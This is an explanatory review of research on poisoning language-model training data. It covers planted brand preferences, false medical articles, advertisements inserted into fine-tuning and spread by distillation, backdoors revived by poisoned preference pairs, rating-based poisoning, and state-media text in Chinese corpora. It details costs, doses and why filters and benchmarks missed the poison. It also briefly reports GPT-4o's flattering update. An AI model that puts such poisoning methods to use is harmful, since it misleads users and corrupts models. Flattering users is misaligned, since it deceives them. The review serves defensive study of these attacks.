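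Larger models may also change more during fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned models of every size the same way. Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally learn faster from poisoned examples, including ones that steer a model's sentiment. If larger models also learn faster from clean examples, the same fine-tuning would overwrite more of what they learned before. A backdoor could survive because clean conversations do not contain its trigger. This explanation fits both trends, but nobody has tested it by fine-tuning models of several sizes for different lengths of time.

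Part of the drop from 19.0 to 2.6 points may come from the way Graf and colleagues ran the test. They questioned the base models in the format of the poison but the fine-tuned models in the developer's chat format, so the format changed along with the training. A larger model may be better at keeping the two formats apart, so that the preference remains but appears only when a question looks like a web comment. Most users would then still see little of the preference, but a developer could not assume that fine-tuning had removed it. The researchers could check this by questioning the fine-tuned models in the old format.

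The comparison with backdoors is also not quite fair. Hu and colleagues' agent had to carry out a task on a computer, which larger models do better whether or not the task is harmful. Choosing between two prepared answers doesn't take that skill, so a larger model has less of an advantage in showing a brand preference.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the bias may not always fade. Theirs survived SFT and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with about a million poisoned tokens for each comparison. Graf and colleagues' largest model saw 52 million tokens about a single pair of brands at the highest poisoning rate, yet kept almost none of the bias. Dose size cannot explain this difference, which probably comes from the fine-tuning data or the poison itself. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on older collections of conversations. They also planted 100 comparisons at once, in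 five chat formats, which may have taught the models something more general about how an assistant compares two things. To separate these causes, researchers would have to put one group's poisoned models through the other group's post-training and then test them with free-form answers.

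## False medical claims in a training corpus

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team at New York University, planted false medical articles with no trigger in training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, they had clinicians read what the poisoned models wrote, whereas the experiments with brands mostly compared the probabilities of prepared answers. They found more harmful text even when the false articles made up only 0.001% of the training tokens.

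### Which medical text an outsider could reach

The researchers worked with the Pile, a popular public collection of 22 datasets. They searched it for 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The technology site TechSpot reports that they found more than 14 million mentions, in about 4.5% of the documents.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* lists seven of the Pile's 22 datasets that would be open to unvetted text if someone assembled the Pile again today, including Common Crawl, GitHub and YouTube subtitles. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), unmoderated web sources supplied 27.4% of the medical concepts in the collection. Most of the rest came from PubMed, the US government's library of biomedical papers.

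The 27.4% figure depends on debatable choices. The researchers counted Wikipedia as stable, though they acknowledged that a well-timed edit could get into a snapshot. PubMed is vetted but still contains papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

### Planting the articles

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write the false articles in the style of medical research. Generating 50,000 of them, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100. They made 5,000 per targeted concept, which suggests they targeted ten of the 20 concepts in each field and kept the other ten as controls.

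The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One model's data had no poison, and the other six covered every combination of the three fields with two poisoning rates, 0.5% and 1% of all training tokens. The training software replaced randomly chosen pieces of ordinary text with false articles, so nearly all the ordinary text about the targeted concepts remained. At the 1% rate, a model trained on about 314 million poisoned tokens, which amounts to about ten passes through the 50,000 false articles.

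For vaccines, the researchers tried much lower rates. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens.

These were base models, so the researchers gave them openings to continue, such as the name of a concept followed by "treatment" or "risks". Clinicians then judged whether each passage could harm a patient, without knowing which model had written it. Six of the ten openings for vaccines were about dangers, safety or side effects, which make alarming text more likely from any model, so the difference from the clean model is more informative than the raw rate of harmful text.

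### The effect at each dose

Models poisoned at 0.5% and 1% wrote more harmful text about the targeted concepts. TechSpot reports that they also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects the false articles had not targeted. The articles may have taught the models something general about how medical text reads as well as particular false claims.

Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a copy of an Ars Technica report, reports that more than 10% of answers about vaccines contained wrong information when 0.01% of the training tokens were poisoned. At 0.001%, more than 7% of the answers were harmful.

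The lowest dose used 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to write. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the researchers' finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This almost certainly means percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% in a rate of about 7% would be only a third of a point, too little to detect by reading hundreds of passages.

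The physician Babatunde Carew, who summarised the study for the site JournalFeed, gives a p-value of 0.038. If the poison had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time. That is modest evidence, especially since the researchers tried several doses. A test that compares passages from two models also does not account for the differences that arise from training the same model with different random seeds. Tian and Rizoiu trained a second truthful model to measure those differences, but Alber and colleagues trained only one model of the smaller size for each field and dose.

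They estimated that the same attack on LLaMA 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles costing less than $100. This is the 2,000 articles multiplied by 20, so it assumes that the poisoning rate determines the effect at any model size. The cost also covers only writing the articles. They put their false articles directly into the training data, whereas Graf and colleagues estimate that a planted web comment has about a 0.13% chance of getting there.

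Some accounts overstate the result. According to Tangermann's headline, the whole model was compromised. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes the experiment as an attack on GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the researchers poisoned neither model.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models did about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One of these, MedQA, has 1,273 exam questions in its test set. If five of them were about vaccines and poisoning turned all five answers from right to wrong, the score would fall by 0.4 percentage points, while the sampling error on a test of that size is more than one point.

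The multiple-choice format also hides damage. The researchers took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the model could not lose a point for a false claim that was not among the options. Another benchmark, PubMedQA, supplies the research abstract that the answer depends on. A model with 1.3 billion parameters also probably gets many of the exam questions wrong whether or not its training data was poisoned.

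Larger models can also keep most of their scores while giving dangerous advice. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful answers to questions about real patient notes. The table compares the poisoned model with versions fine-tuned on clean answers. Each cell gives the clean result, then the poisoned result, in percent.

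| Aim of the attack | Behaviour | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage vaccination | Recommends vaccine: 99.5, 20.4 | 81.9, 78.9 | 73.6, 69.9 | 64.3, 62.3 |
| Recommend dangerous drug combinations | Recommends combination: 0.5, 60.2 | 80.8, 80.2 | 73.1, 71.7 | 67.7, 61.2 |
| Order unnecessary tests | Recommends MRI scan: 45.5, 97.0 | 80.2, 81.5 | 72.4, 72.7 | 61.6, 64.3 |

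Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark scores as similar, but two of the drops are more than three times their standard error, so the benchmarks did detect a change. Still, the three clean models differed from one another by up to six points on PubMedQA, and a four-point drop on a general medical exam would give no reason to suspect vaccines in particular.

A benchmark score can also fall for reasons unrelated to the falsehood. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a false claim about the spleen, its score on MMLU, a 14,042-question test of general knowledge, fell by 8.0 points. Matched training on true statements lowered the score almost as much, so the falsehood accounted for only 0.2 points of the drop. Outside medicine, *PoisonForge* (2026) compared 12 poisoned models with the originals on three general benchmarks and found an average difference of 1.0 point.

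To find a planted medical claim, a tester has to ask about the right subject and read the answers, but the tester usually doesn't know which subject the attacker chose.

### Attempts to repair a poisoned model

Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on their 4-billion-parameter models, and none significantly reduced the harmful text. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, put the most relevant PubMed abstract in the prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers.

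The test of these remedies is weak evidence for TechSpot's claim that they are ineffective. The researchers tried the first two on the model with the lowest dose, where the poison had added only about five points of harm, so they could easily have missed a remedy that removed half of it. They also acknowledge in the supplement that the models had not been trained to follow instructions or use retrieved text, and that the results might differ for models that had. The brand preference in Graf and colleagues' study mostly disappeared during broader fine-tuning, and a medical falsehood might too.

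Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on poisoned answers left larger extreme values in the parameters it adjusted. Shrinking those values in Llama-3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, cut the X-ray-promoting attack's success rate from 100% to 72%, but helped less against some other attacks.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues' own defence leaves the model unchanged and checks its answers against a knowledge graph, a database of concepts linked by relations such as "may treat" and "may cause". GPT-4 breaks a passage into claims, each consisting of two concepts and the relation between them. A smaller language model matches these to the nearest entries in the graph, for example matching "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". The software then looks for the whole claim among the graph's 416,302 relations and flags it if it is missing.

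Negative claims need another step, because the graph mostly records what is true. To check "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the software looks up the positive claim, fails to find it and reverses the verdict, so the sentence correctly passes. The software would also pass a false claim that a drug doesn't treat a disease if the graph lacked that use of the drug.

The checker caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 85.7%. The table also shows results for a version that apparently used claims extracted by hand, and for one that used a different graph, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). The last column is calculated from the other three.

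| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 78.1% | 80.3% | 91.9% | about 56% |
| Manual extraction | 85.5% | 80.9% | 93.0% | about 22% |
| UMLS graph | 69.9% | 72.1% | 94.5% | about 92% |

The main version's precision is high only because about 71% of its test passages were harmful, as the same figures imply. If 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, roughly the rate at the lowest vaccine dose, the checker would catch 64 of them but also flag about 525 of the 930 harmless answers. Only about one flag in nine would be right. Eric Oermann, whose team ran the study, told NYU Langone that the method "could provide robust protection", which seems optimistic given so many false alarms.

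The matching itself works well. The checker was 99.4% accurate on a mix of claims taken directly from the graph and scrambled versions of them, so most of its errors on real passages must come from extracting the claims or from gaps in the graph. UMLS did badly because it contained few relations of the right kind. It had no path even from appendicitis to appendectomy.

In *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) got better results from a 2025 version of UMLS by following paths through several concepts instead of looking for a direct link. Their scores matched clinicians' judgments considerably better than earlier automatic measures did. If a concept is missing from the graph, their software leaves the claim unscored, which avoids a false alarm but could let a planted falsehood through.

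*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) measured how much gaps in a graph's coverage matter. The team first checked answers from a medical model, Meditron3-8B, against retrieved documents alone, and 14.6% of the claims were marked as contradicted. Adding a graph that covered 62.7% of the relevant pairs of concepts raised the figure to 27.3%, largely through false alarms. With a graph that covered 94.2% of the pairs, the figure was 15.7%, and it fell to 13.5% when the team used that graph only where it strongly conflicted with a claim the documents seemed to support. Both teams studied models' ordinary errors, so neither showed how well such a checker handles deliberate poisoning.

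### Newer models and attacks through the prompt

Yang and colleagues also compared poisoned fine-tuning with malicious instructions in the prompt. The instructions cut GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations from 88.1% of cases to 6.5%, while poisoned fine-tuning cut them to 20.4%. The two attacks produced dangerous drug combinations at about the same rate, 61.2% and 60.2%. The exception was PMC-Llama, a medical model that follows instructions poorly. It recommended dangerous combinations in 11.4% of cases under the prompt attack and 74.1% after poisoned fine-tuning.

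The newer GPT-4o resisted the attacks no better than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the older Llama 2 models. But this attacker has much more access than someone who can only publish web pages, and the fine-tuning attack needed many poisoned examples. Recommendations of CT scans and X-rays, for instance, kept rising until about 75% of the examples were poisoned.

An outsider can also get false claims into a model's prompt through web search. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team published two blog posts and two mock research papers about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented. By April, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as real, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms matched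 it. The short delay suggests that the chatbots found the material by searching, although the article does not confirm this. Four documents were enough in this data void, a topic on which little else had been written. On vaccines, where honest text is plentiful, Alber and colleagues put 2,000 articles directly into the training data and raised the rate of harmful answers by about five points.

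## Advertisements planted in fine-tuning data

An attacker who can add examples to post-training data needs far fewer of them than one who relies on web pages. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues, 2025), 25 examples in a training set of 10,000 made a model advertise an invented company. By comparison, the smallest number of false vaccine articles that Alber and colleagues tried was 2,000.

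Post-training sets are small enough for developers to train on each example several times, and Chaudhari and colleagues trained on theirs ten times. Each example is a request followed by a reply, which is also how people will use the model, and developers often train the model to reproduce only the reply. An advertisement planted in the replies therefore trains the model directly to answer that way. It also comes late in training, so its effect is not weakened by the kind of fine-tuning that removed most of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' study.

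Experiments of this kind go back to 2023. Wan and colleagues used the name "Joe Biden" as the trigger in 100 poisoned examples, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025). Manli Shu and colleagues trained models to include a brand name in their answers. Jun Yan and colleagues made a model answer questions on a chosen subject as if each question came with a hidden instruction.

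### Twenty-five advertisements for Gibble

Chaudhari and colleagues started with the assistant version of Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 500 examples from each of 20 tasks, plus 25 planted examples of another task, summarising product reviews. Each planted example summarised a review but also promoted a company called Gibble. One model trained this way summarised a customer's complaint that a glass broke and cut their feet. It reported the fault, then suggested looking for an alternative on Gibble Shopping.

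After training, the model advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its summaries of new reviews, on average over three runs. A model trained without the planted examples never did. The advertisements did not appear in other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarising film reviews or judging whether a product review was positive, so a tester who tried only those tasks would have missed them.

In a second version, the researchers planted 50 examples from a mixture of tasks. The model then advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its replies on those tasks and in 5.6% of its replies on tasks that appeared in neither the planted examples nor the rest of the training data. One reply correctly found the two numbers in a list that add up to 53, then recommended Gibble Sheets for working on spreadsheets with colleagues.

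The poisoning rate of 0.25% makes the attack look more powerful than it was. The 20 clean tasks did not include review summaries, so the 25 advertisements were apparently the only examples of their task. The clean data did not train the model to summarise reviews in any other way, much as clean text does not train it to ignore a rare trigger. A commercial post-training set may well contain hundreds of clean review summaries, and the experiment does not show how many of them it would take to cancel out 25 advertisements.

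The same method worked for less obvious biases, which have no fixed word that a filter could search for. The researchers say their organisations' rules prevented them from testing propaganda, so they used harmless stand-ins. One model set 76.0% of its children's poems in the United States when nothing in the request called for it, and another suggested a meat dish in 46.8% of its summaries of recipe reviews.

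### From one model to the next

Developers often train a small, cheap model on the outputs of a larger one, a process called distillation. Chaudhari and colleagues had the poisoned model answer 5,000 questions from ten tasks, then trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on the answers without adding more poison. The table shows how often each model advertised Gibble.

| Planted examples | Tested on | First model | Distilled model |
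|---|---|---|---|
| 25, all review summaries | Review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25, all review summaries | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50, mixed tasks | Tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50, mixed tasks | New tasks | 5.6% | 33.4% |

The increases on familiar tasks are no larger than the variation between runs. But the distilled model also advertised more than its teacher in three other pairings, two of which combined Gemma with Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The increase on new tasks is much clearer. Chaudhari and colleagues emphasise a 29-fold increase in one pairing, from 1.6% to 46.8%. The factor is so large partly because the starting rate was so low.

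The bias may spread because the second model is trained on far more advertisements than the first. The first model learned from 50 advertisements among 10,000 examples. If it then advertised in 69.2% of its 5,000 answers, the second model learned from about 3,460 advertisements. Most of its training answers contained one, so it could learn to advertise in any answer. In the version with 25 examples, only review summaries would have contained advertisements, about 350 of the 500. The other 4,500 answers would have had none, which would have taught the second model not to advertise outside review summaries.

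The developer of the second model may have had no contact with the attacker or the poisoned data. But the bias spreads only if that developer asks the first model the kind of question that triggers the advertisements. A preference can also pass between related models through text that never mentions it, as Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* with two copies of the same model.

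### What the checks missed

Chaudhari and colleagues tried automatic checks on the planted examples, and none would have removed them. A filter that discards text with high perplexity would have removed clean examples first, because the advertisements had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for ordinary replies in the dataset. Standard bias detectors look for toxic language or insults to social groups, which the advertisements did not contain. The researchers also had a language model rate examples for bias from 1 to 10, and it gave the advertisements the same low scores as clean text.

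One detector did find a difference, classing 61.4% of the clean replies as negative in tone but only 32.9% of the poisoned replies to the same requests. A developer would need clean replies for comparison to notice this, and could then use those instead of the poisoned ones.

Benchmark testing after training didn't reveal the poisoning either. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on 500 MMLU questions from five subjects, as in the medical experiments.

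None of these tests looked specifically for advertising, so a developer could devise harder ones. A search for brand names that recur in unrelated replies would probably have found Gibble, though not the American poems. Chaudhari and colleagues propose writing rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending other products in a review summary, and having a language model check every example against them. They did not test this idea, and it can catch only what the developer has thought to forbid.

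### Which content takes hold

*PoisonForge*, a 2026 paper by a team that included some of the same researchers, systematically varied the planted content. The team fine-tuned 12 open models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. In the main test, the poisoned examples taught the model to mention a particular year, animal, place or person whenever it wrote a poem from a title. The clean examples again did not include the target task.

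The planted content appeared in 38.8% of new poems, averaged over all models and all versions of the attack. With the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. The content appeared in about 0.5% of replies on other tasks.

Repetition made the most difference. When the poisoned poems mentioned a fixed word five times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 26.0% to 57.7%. The researchers also tried to plant whole categories, such as any country in Central America. With five mentions per poem, this worked 77.9% of the time for years, 59.4% for places and 51.4% for animals, but only 12.7% for people. The ten poisoned examples for years contained seven different years, and the models used 39 on average, so they had learned the category. For people, the models mostly repeated two or three names from the examples. An advertiser usually wants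 one name repeated, and a single fixed name succeeded 50.4% of the time.

Planted content appeared less often in longer replies. A word that appeared once in each poisoned example came up in 33.7% of replies of about 100 words, but only 11.4% of replies of about 1,000 words. Planted content also appeared less often when requests were more detailed. On average, it appeared in 39% of poems written from a title of about three words, 22% of stories based on a short summary, and 12% of stories that had to include a list of facts. Advertisements may be less affected, because the model can add them after the answer, as it did with Gibble Sheets.

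Planting a word worked more often when the word was common on the web, such as "birds", than when it was rarer, such as "Guatemala". That would favour famous brands, but the comparison covers only four words, and planting "Gibble" worked even though no such company existed. Model size made no significant difference.

The training method mattered far more than model size. Most of these runs used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when all the parameters were trained. *PoisonForge* attributes the difference to the poison being diluted across many more parameters. But the researchers also used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, and in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs a higher learning rate reduced the number of poisoned examples needed. Chaudhari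 and colleagues' attack still worked when they trained all the parameters in their runs with poems and recipes, so full training isn't reliable protection. Training three models to predict the requests as well as the replies cut the average success rate from 38.6% to 17.7%.

### Whether later training removes an advertisement

Neither experiment continued past supervised fine-tuning. After that stage, most chatbots go through preference training, for example with DPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that preference training disabled a backdoor planted in fine-tuning, as long as the preference data was clean.

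The same researchers then poisoned the preference data too, by swapping the better and worse replies wherever the trigger appeared. In their smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, poisoning up to 4% of the fine-tuning examples about harmful requests had no effect after clean preference training. Swapping 1.5% of the preference pairs made the backdoor work 92.8% of the time, without any poisoned fine-tuning examples. When they split the same total between the two stages, poisoning 0.5% of the fine-tuning examples and 1% of the pairs, the backdoor worked every time.

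Those figures are for DPO. An older method first trains a separate reward model to predict which reply people prefer, then trains the chatbot to score well with it. With this method, swapping 5% of the pairs had almost no effect by itself. In the larger models, but not the smallest, it did revive a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Clean preference training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

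An advertisement might fare better than that backdoor, because the clean preference pairs directly contradicted the backdoor, while ordinary pairs may not cover product recommendations in review summaries. It might also fare worse, because the people or models that compare replies may dislike irrelevant advertising and so train the model against it.

### Planting claims through user ratings

Some preference data comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies. Users can't write the replies, but they can influence them and then rate them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asks a model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and who rewards the false one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned.

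One false claim described an invented animal, the wag. The model chose this claim over the truth in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterwards. But when the researchers asked what a wag was, the model gave its original answer, even with 2,000 of 5,000 ratings poisoned. It repeated the claim only when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, and then in 16% of its answers.

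An attacker who can only rate replies is much weaker than one who can write them. When the researchers wrote the false answers into the training data themselves, 200 examples were enough to make the model give the false claim in 93% of free answers.

Free-form answers were easier to change when the model could already produce the unwanted behaviour. With the usual 200 poisoned ratings, the model included an insecure piece of code in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening an existing habit is easier than introducing a new fact. They did not test a brand, but if they are right, ratings might work better for promoting Citroën, which models have already seen in training and sometimes praise, than for promoting an unknown company.

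The results also depend on the training method. With DPO, the researchers report rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in free answers, although they call its effects comparable. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that preference data acts on a model indirectly, which makes the effect hard to predict, and cites theoretical work in which an attacker may need to add many preference pairs.

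User ratings influence real products. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. Its tests before release had mostly looked good, and only some expert testers felt that something was off.

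This reflected the combined preferences of a great many users, and OpenAI mixed it with other signals, so it does not show that a few hundred hostile ratings could plant a brand in a model's answers. In most of their tests, Hillel and colleagues assumed that the attacker's ratings made up a tenth of the data, which would take a huge number of accounts on a service the size of ChatGPT. In their multiple-choice tests with false financial news, however, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share, and 100 among 10,000 clean ones still had a strong effect.

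### Who could reach the data

The companies do use outside sources. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude 4's training data included material from data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share their chats. Since September 2025, however, the company may train on users' chats unless they turn this off, according to Wheeler (2025) in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*.

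Contractors have the most useful access because they write the replies that the model will imitate. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that an attacker could pay some contractors to insert biased examples, since thousands of them work remotely with little supervision and a slanted reply can look like a stylistic choice. The researchers did not try this themselves. One worker could easily write 25 examples, but the attacker would have to choose a task that the developer assigns.

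Press investigations show that outsiders can get poor work and false identities into this system. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contractors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's models with gibberish and wrong information between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many were paid for it. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, replied in a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) that it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. No public evidence shows how much got through, and a careful advertisement would be harder to spot than gibberish.

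AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts at Outlier, a Scale AI company that hires people to train chatbots. Workers in countries such as Kenya use accounts registered to Europeans or Americans, mainly because those accounts pay more. One contact told the reporters that he prepared ten accounts a day. The reporters paid another seller $100 but never received an account. Outlier says it verifies identities and deactivates suspicious accounts, and one contact complained that it had blocked 40 of his. The investigation found people seeking wages, but no one trying to bias a model.

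An attacker doesn't need a false identity to publish a poisoned dataset. *PoisonForge* assumes that developers download fine-tuning data from sites such as Hugging Face without checking it. The researchers did not test this by uploading a poisoned dataset to see whether anyone would use it. The assumption is plausible for a small company adapting an open model, but less so for a large laboratory, which has more staff to check what it downloads and can commission its own examples.

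The laboratories' secrecy about their data both hinders and protects an attacker. An attacker outside the laboratory does not know which tasks it is collecting, what its reviewers reject, or how many honest examples will compete with the planted ones. But other outsiders cannot inspect the data for poison. A California law has required developers to describe their training data since January 2026, and Goodwin (2026), a law firm, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published statements. PYMNTS notes that the statements list general categories, such as data from third parties and data written by people, and name no datasets.

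A contractor who planted advertisements would also risk being identified, unlike someone posting web comments. If a model promoted Gibble in two-thirds of its review summaries, users would soon notice, and the supplier could presumably trace the examples to the account that submitted them. The contractor would be much harder to identify if they had bought the account under another person's name.

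## Chinese state media in training data: influence at the scale of a government

An advertiser or a dishonest contractor has to get new text into a model's training data, but the Chinese government had already spread its own account of Chinese politics across the web before chatbots became popular. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces that account from the web to the answers of commercial chatbots in six studies. No single study proves every step, so the argument depends on how well the six fit together.

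### Official text in an open corpus

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party's propaganda office, orders newspapers to print articles it has scripted. Some of the same researchers had earlier identified 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably came from such orders. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call the two collections state-coordinated media.

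For the first study, they looked for this material in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl that contains 189 million Chinese documents. They compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if they scored at least 0.2 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. To check this cutoff, two assistants read pairs that scored just above it. One judged that the documents in 86% of the pairs had copied from each other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% had.

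About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

There were 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own website. That comparison somewhat understates Wikipedia's presence, because other sites copy its articles too. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text the same way they had searched for the official text, the ratio fell to 12.

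Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Most shared passages with the official text rather than reprinting whole articles, often on pages that combined several unrelated items. Waight and colleagues think the main cause is that standard official phrases spread across the Chinese internet, which can happen without any order to print them.

A count by website therefore misses most of this text, and a developer who blocked every official website would still collect most of the official wording. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched another open corpus for the web addresses of state media and found that those sites supplied 0.2% of its Chinese pages. In CulturaX, matching documents make up 1.64% of the Chinese total, and 12% of them are on known government and news sites, which also comes to 0.2% of the total.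 The two figures cover different sets of sites, so the agreement is partly luck.

### Phrases that commercial models can recite

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study tested whether their models could reproduce official text. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were typical of the state-coordinated articles and rare elsewhere. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five GPT and Claude models did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, not counting refusals.

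The models recited official phrases at least as often as phrases typical of the rest of the Chinese web, although the ordinary phrases should have been easier to complete. Several published examples of ordinary phrases are standard notices, such as a statement that a website does not endorse the articles it republishes. In a sample of CulturaX, 44% of the openings of ordinary phrases had only one possible ending, compared with 6% of the official openings. The models therefore probably memorized the official phrases rather than guessing their endings.

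Memorisation is good evidence that the models were trained on official wording, but it does not show where that wording came from. A slogan could have come from a newspaper, a school's website or somebody's blog. A model can also recite a slogan without giving answers that are more favourable to the government. The third study examined how favourable the answers were.

### Training a model on official news

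Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news and a second on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted news by broad topic, year and length. They trained a third on general Chinese web text, after removing anything that resembled the state-coordinated articles.

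Each copy trained on 64,000 pieces of text, and the researchers saved a version after every 6,400. They fine-tuned every version on the same 6,706 instructions and answers, nearly all in English. Then they asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer the original model gave after the same fine-tuning.

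After training on 6,400 pieces of scripted news, the model's new answer was more favourable in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall change. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes. After training on all 64,000 pieces of scripted news, the model called China a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted news also denied that China is an autocracy, but called its system a hybrid. The copy trained on general web text still called China an autocracy.

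All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable on average, and scripted news had the largest effect. Its uniform wording may have made it easier to learn. However, the researchers matched the topics only broadly, so differences in subject matter may partly explain why scripted news had a larger effect than other news.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese and weaker in English. Among other languages, it was largest in Japanese, followed by Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese. The main results also held for Llama 3.1, a newer model with 8 billion parameters.

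### Why 6,400 cannot be compared with 250

The 6,400 pieces can't be compared directly with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, because those documents were scattered through billions of tokens of clean text. In the Llama experiment, the added pretraining contained only the chosen kind of Chinese text, and no other pretraining followed it. Text used late in training tends to have more influence than earlier text, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2's earlier training also included little Chinese text that could offset the official news.

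The researchers first tested the model at 6,400 pieces, so a smaller number might have been enough. Each piece held up to 512 tokens, for a total of up to 3.3 million, or about eight times as many as the 250 documents contained. The outcomes also differ, since one is a general lean in answers about politics and the other is gibberish after a trigger.

One of Nature's anonymous referees objected that commercial developers mix official text with neutral and critical writing, so an experiment that trains a model on almost nothing but propaganda does not represent commercial models. Waight and colleagues replied that official text makes up a large part of what CulturaX contains about Chinese leaders and institutions, and that fine-tuning still came after the training on that text. They agreed that the experiment cannot reproduce commercial training. The experiment shows that official news can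 shift a model's answers, but it does not measure how much official news has shifted the answers of ChatGPT or Claude.

The fine-tuning was also light by commercial standards. When the researchers translated the same instructions and answers into Chinese, the effect of the official news weakened. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuning that removed most of the brand preference and the test questions were both in English. A preference may last longer when a developer does most of the post-training in another language.

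### The same question in Chinese and English

If official Chinese text influences commercial models, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction, first with human judges. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated each answer into the other. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese then compared the two answers in one language, without knowing which was the translation. On average, 75.3% of them judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

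The researchers then used language models as judges for a larger set of 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable in the following share of comparisons:

| Model | More favourable in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The larger model in each family showed the greater difference. By contrast, the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted faded in larger models. But official text is far more varied than their planted answers, and larger models may learn more from it.

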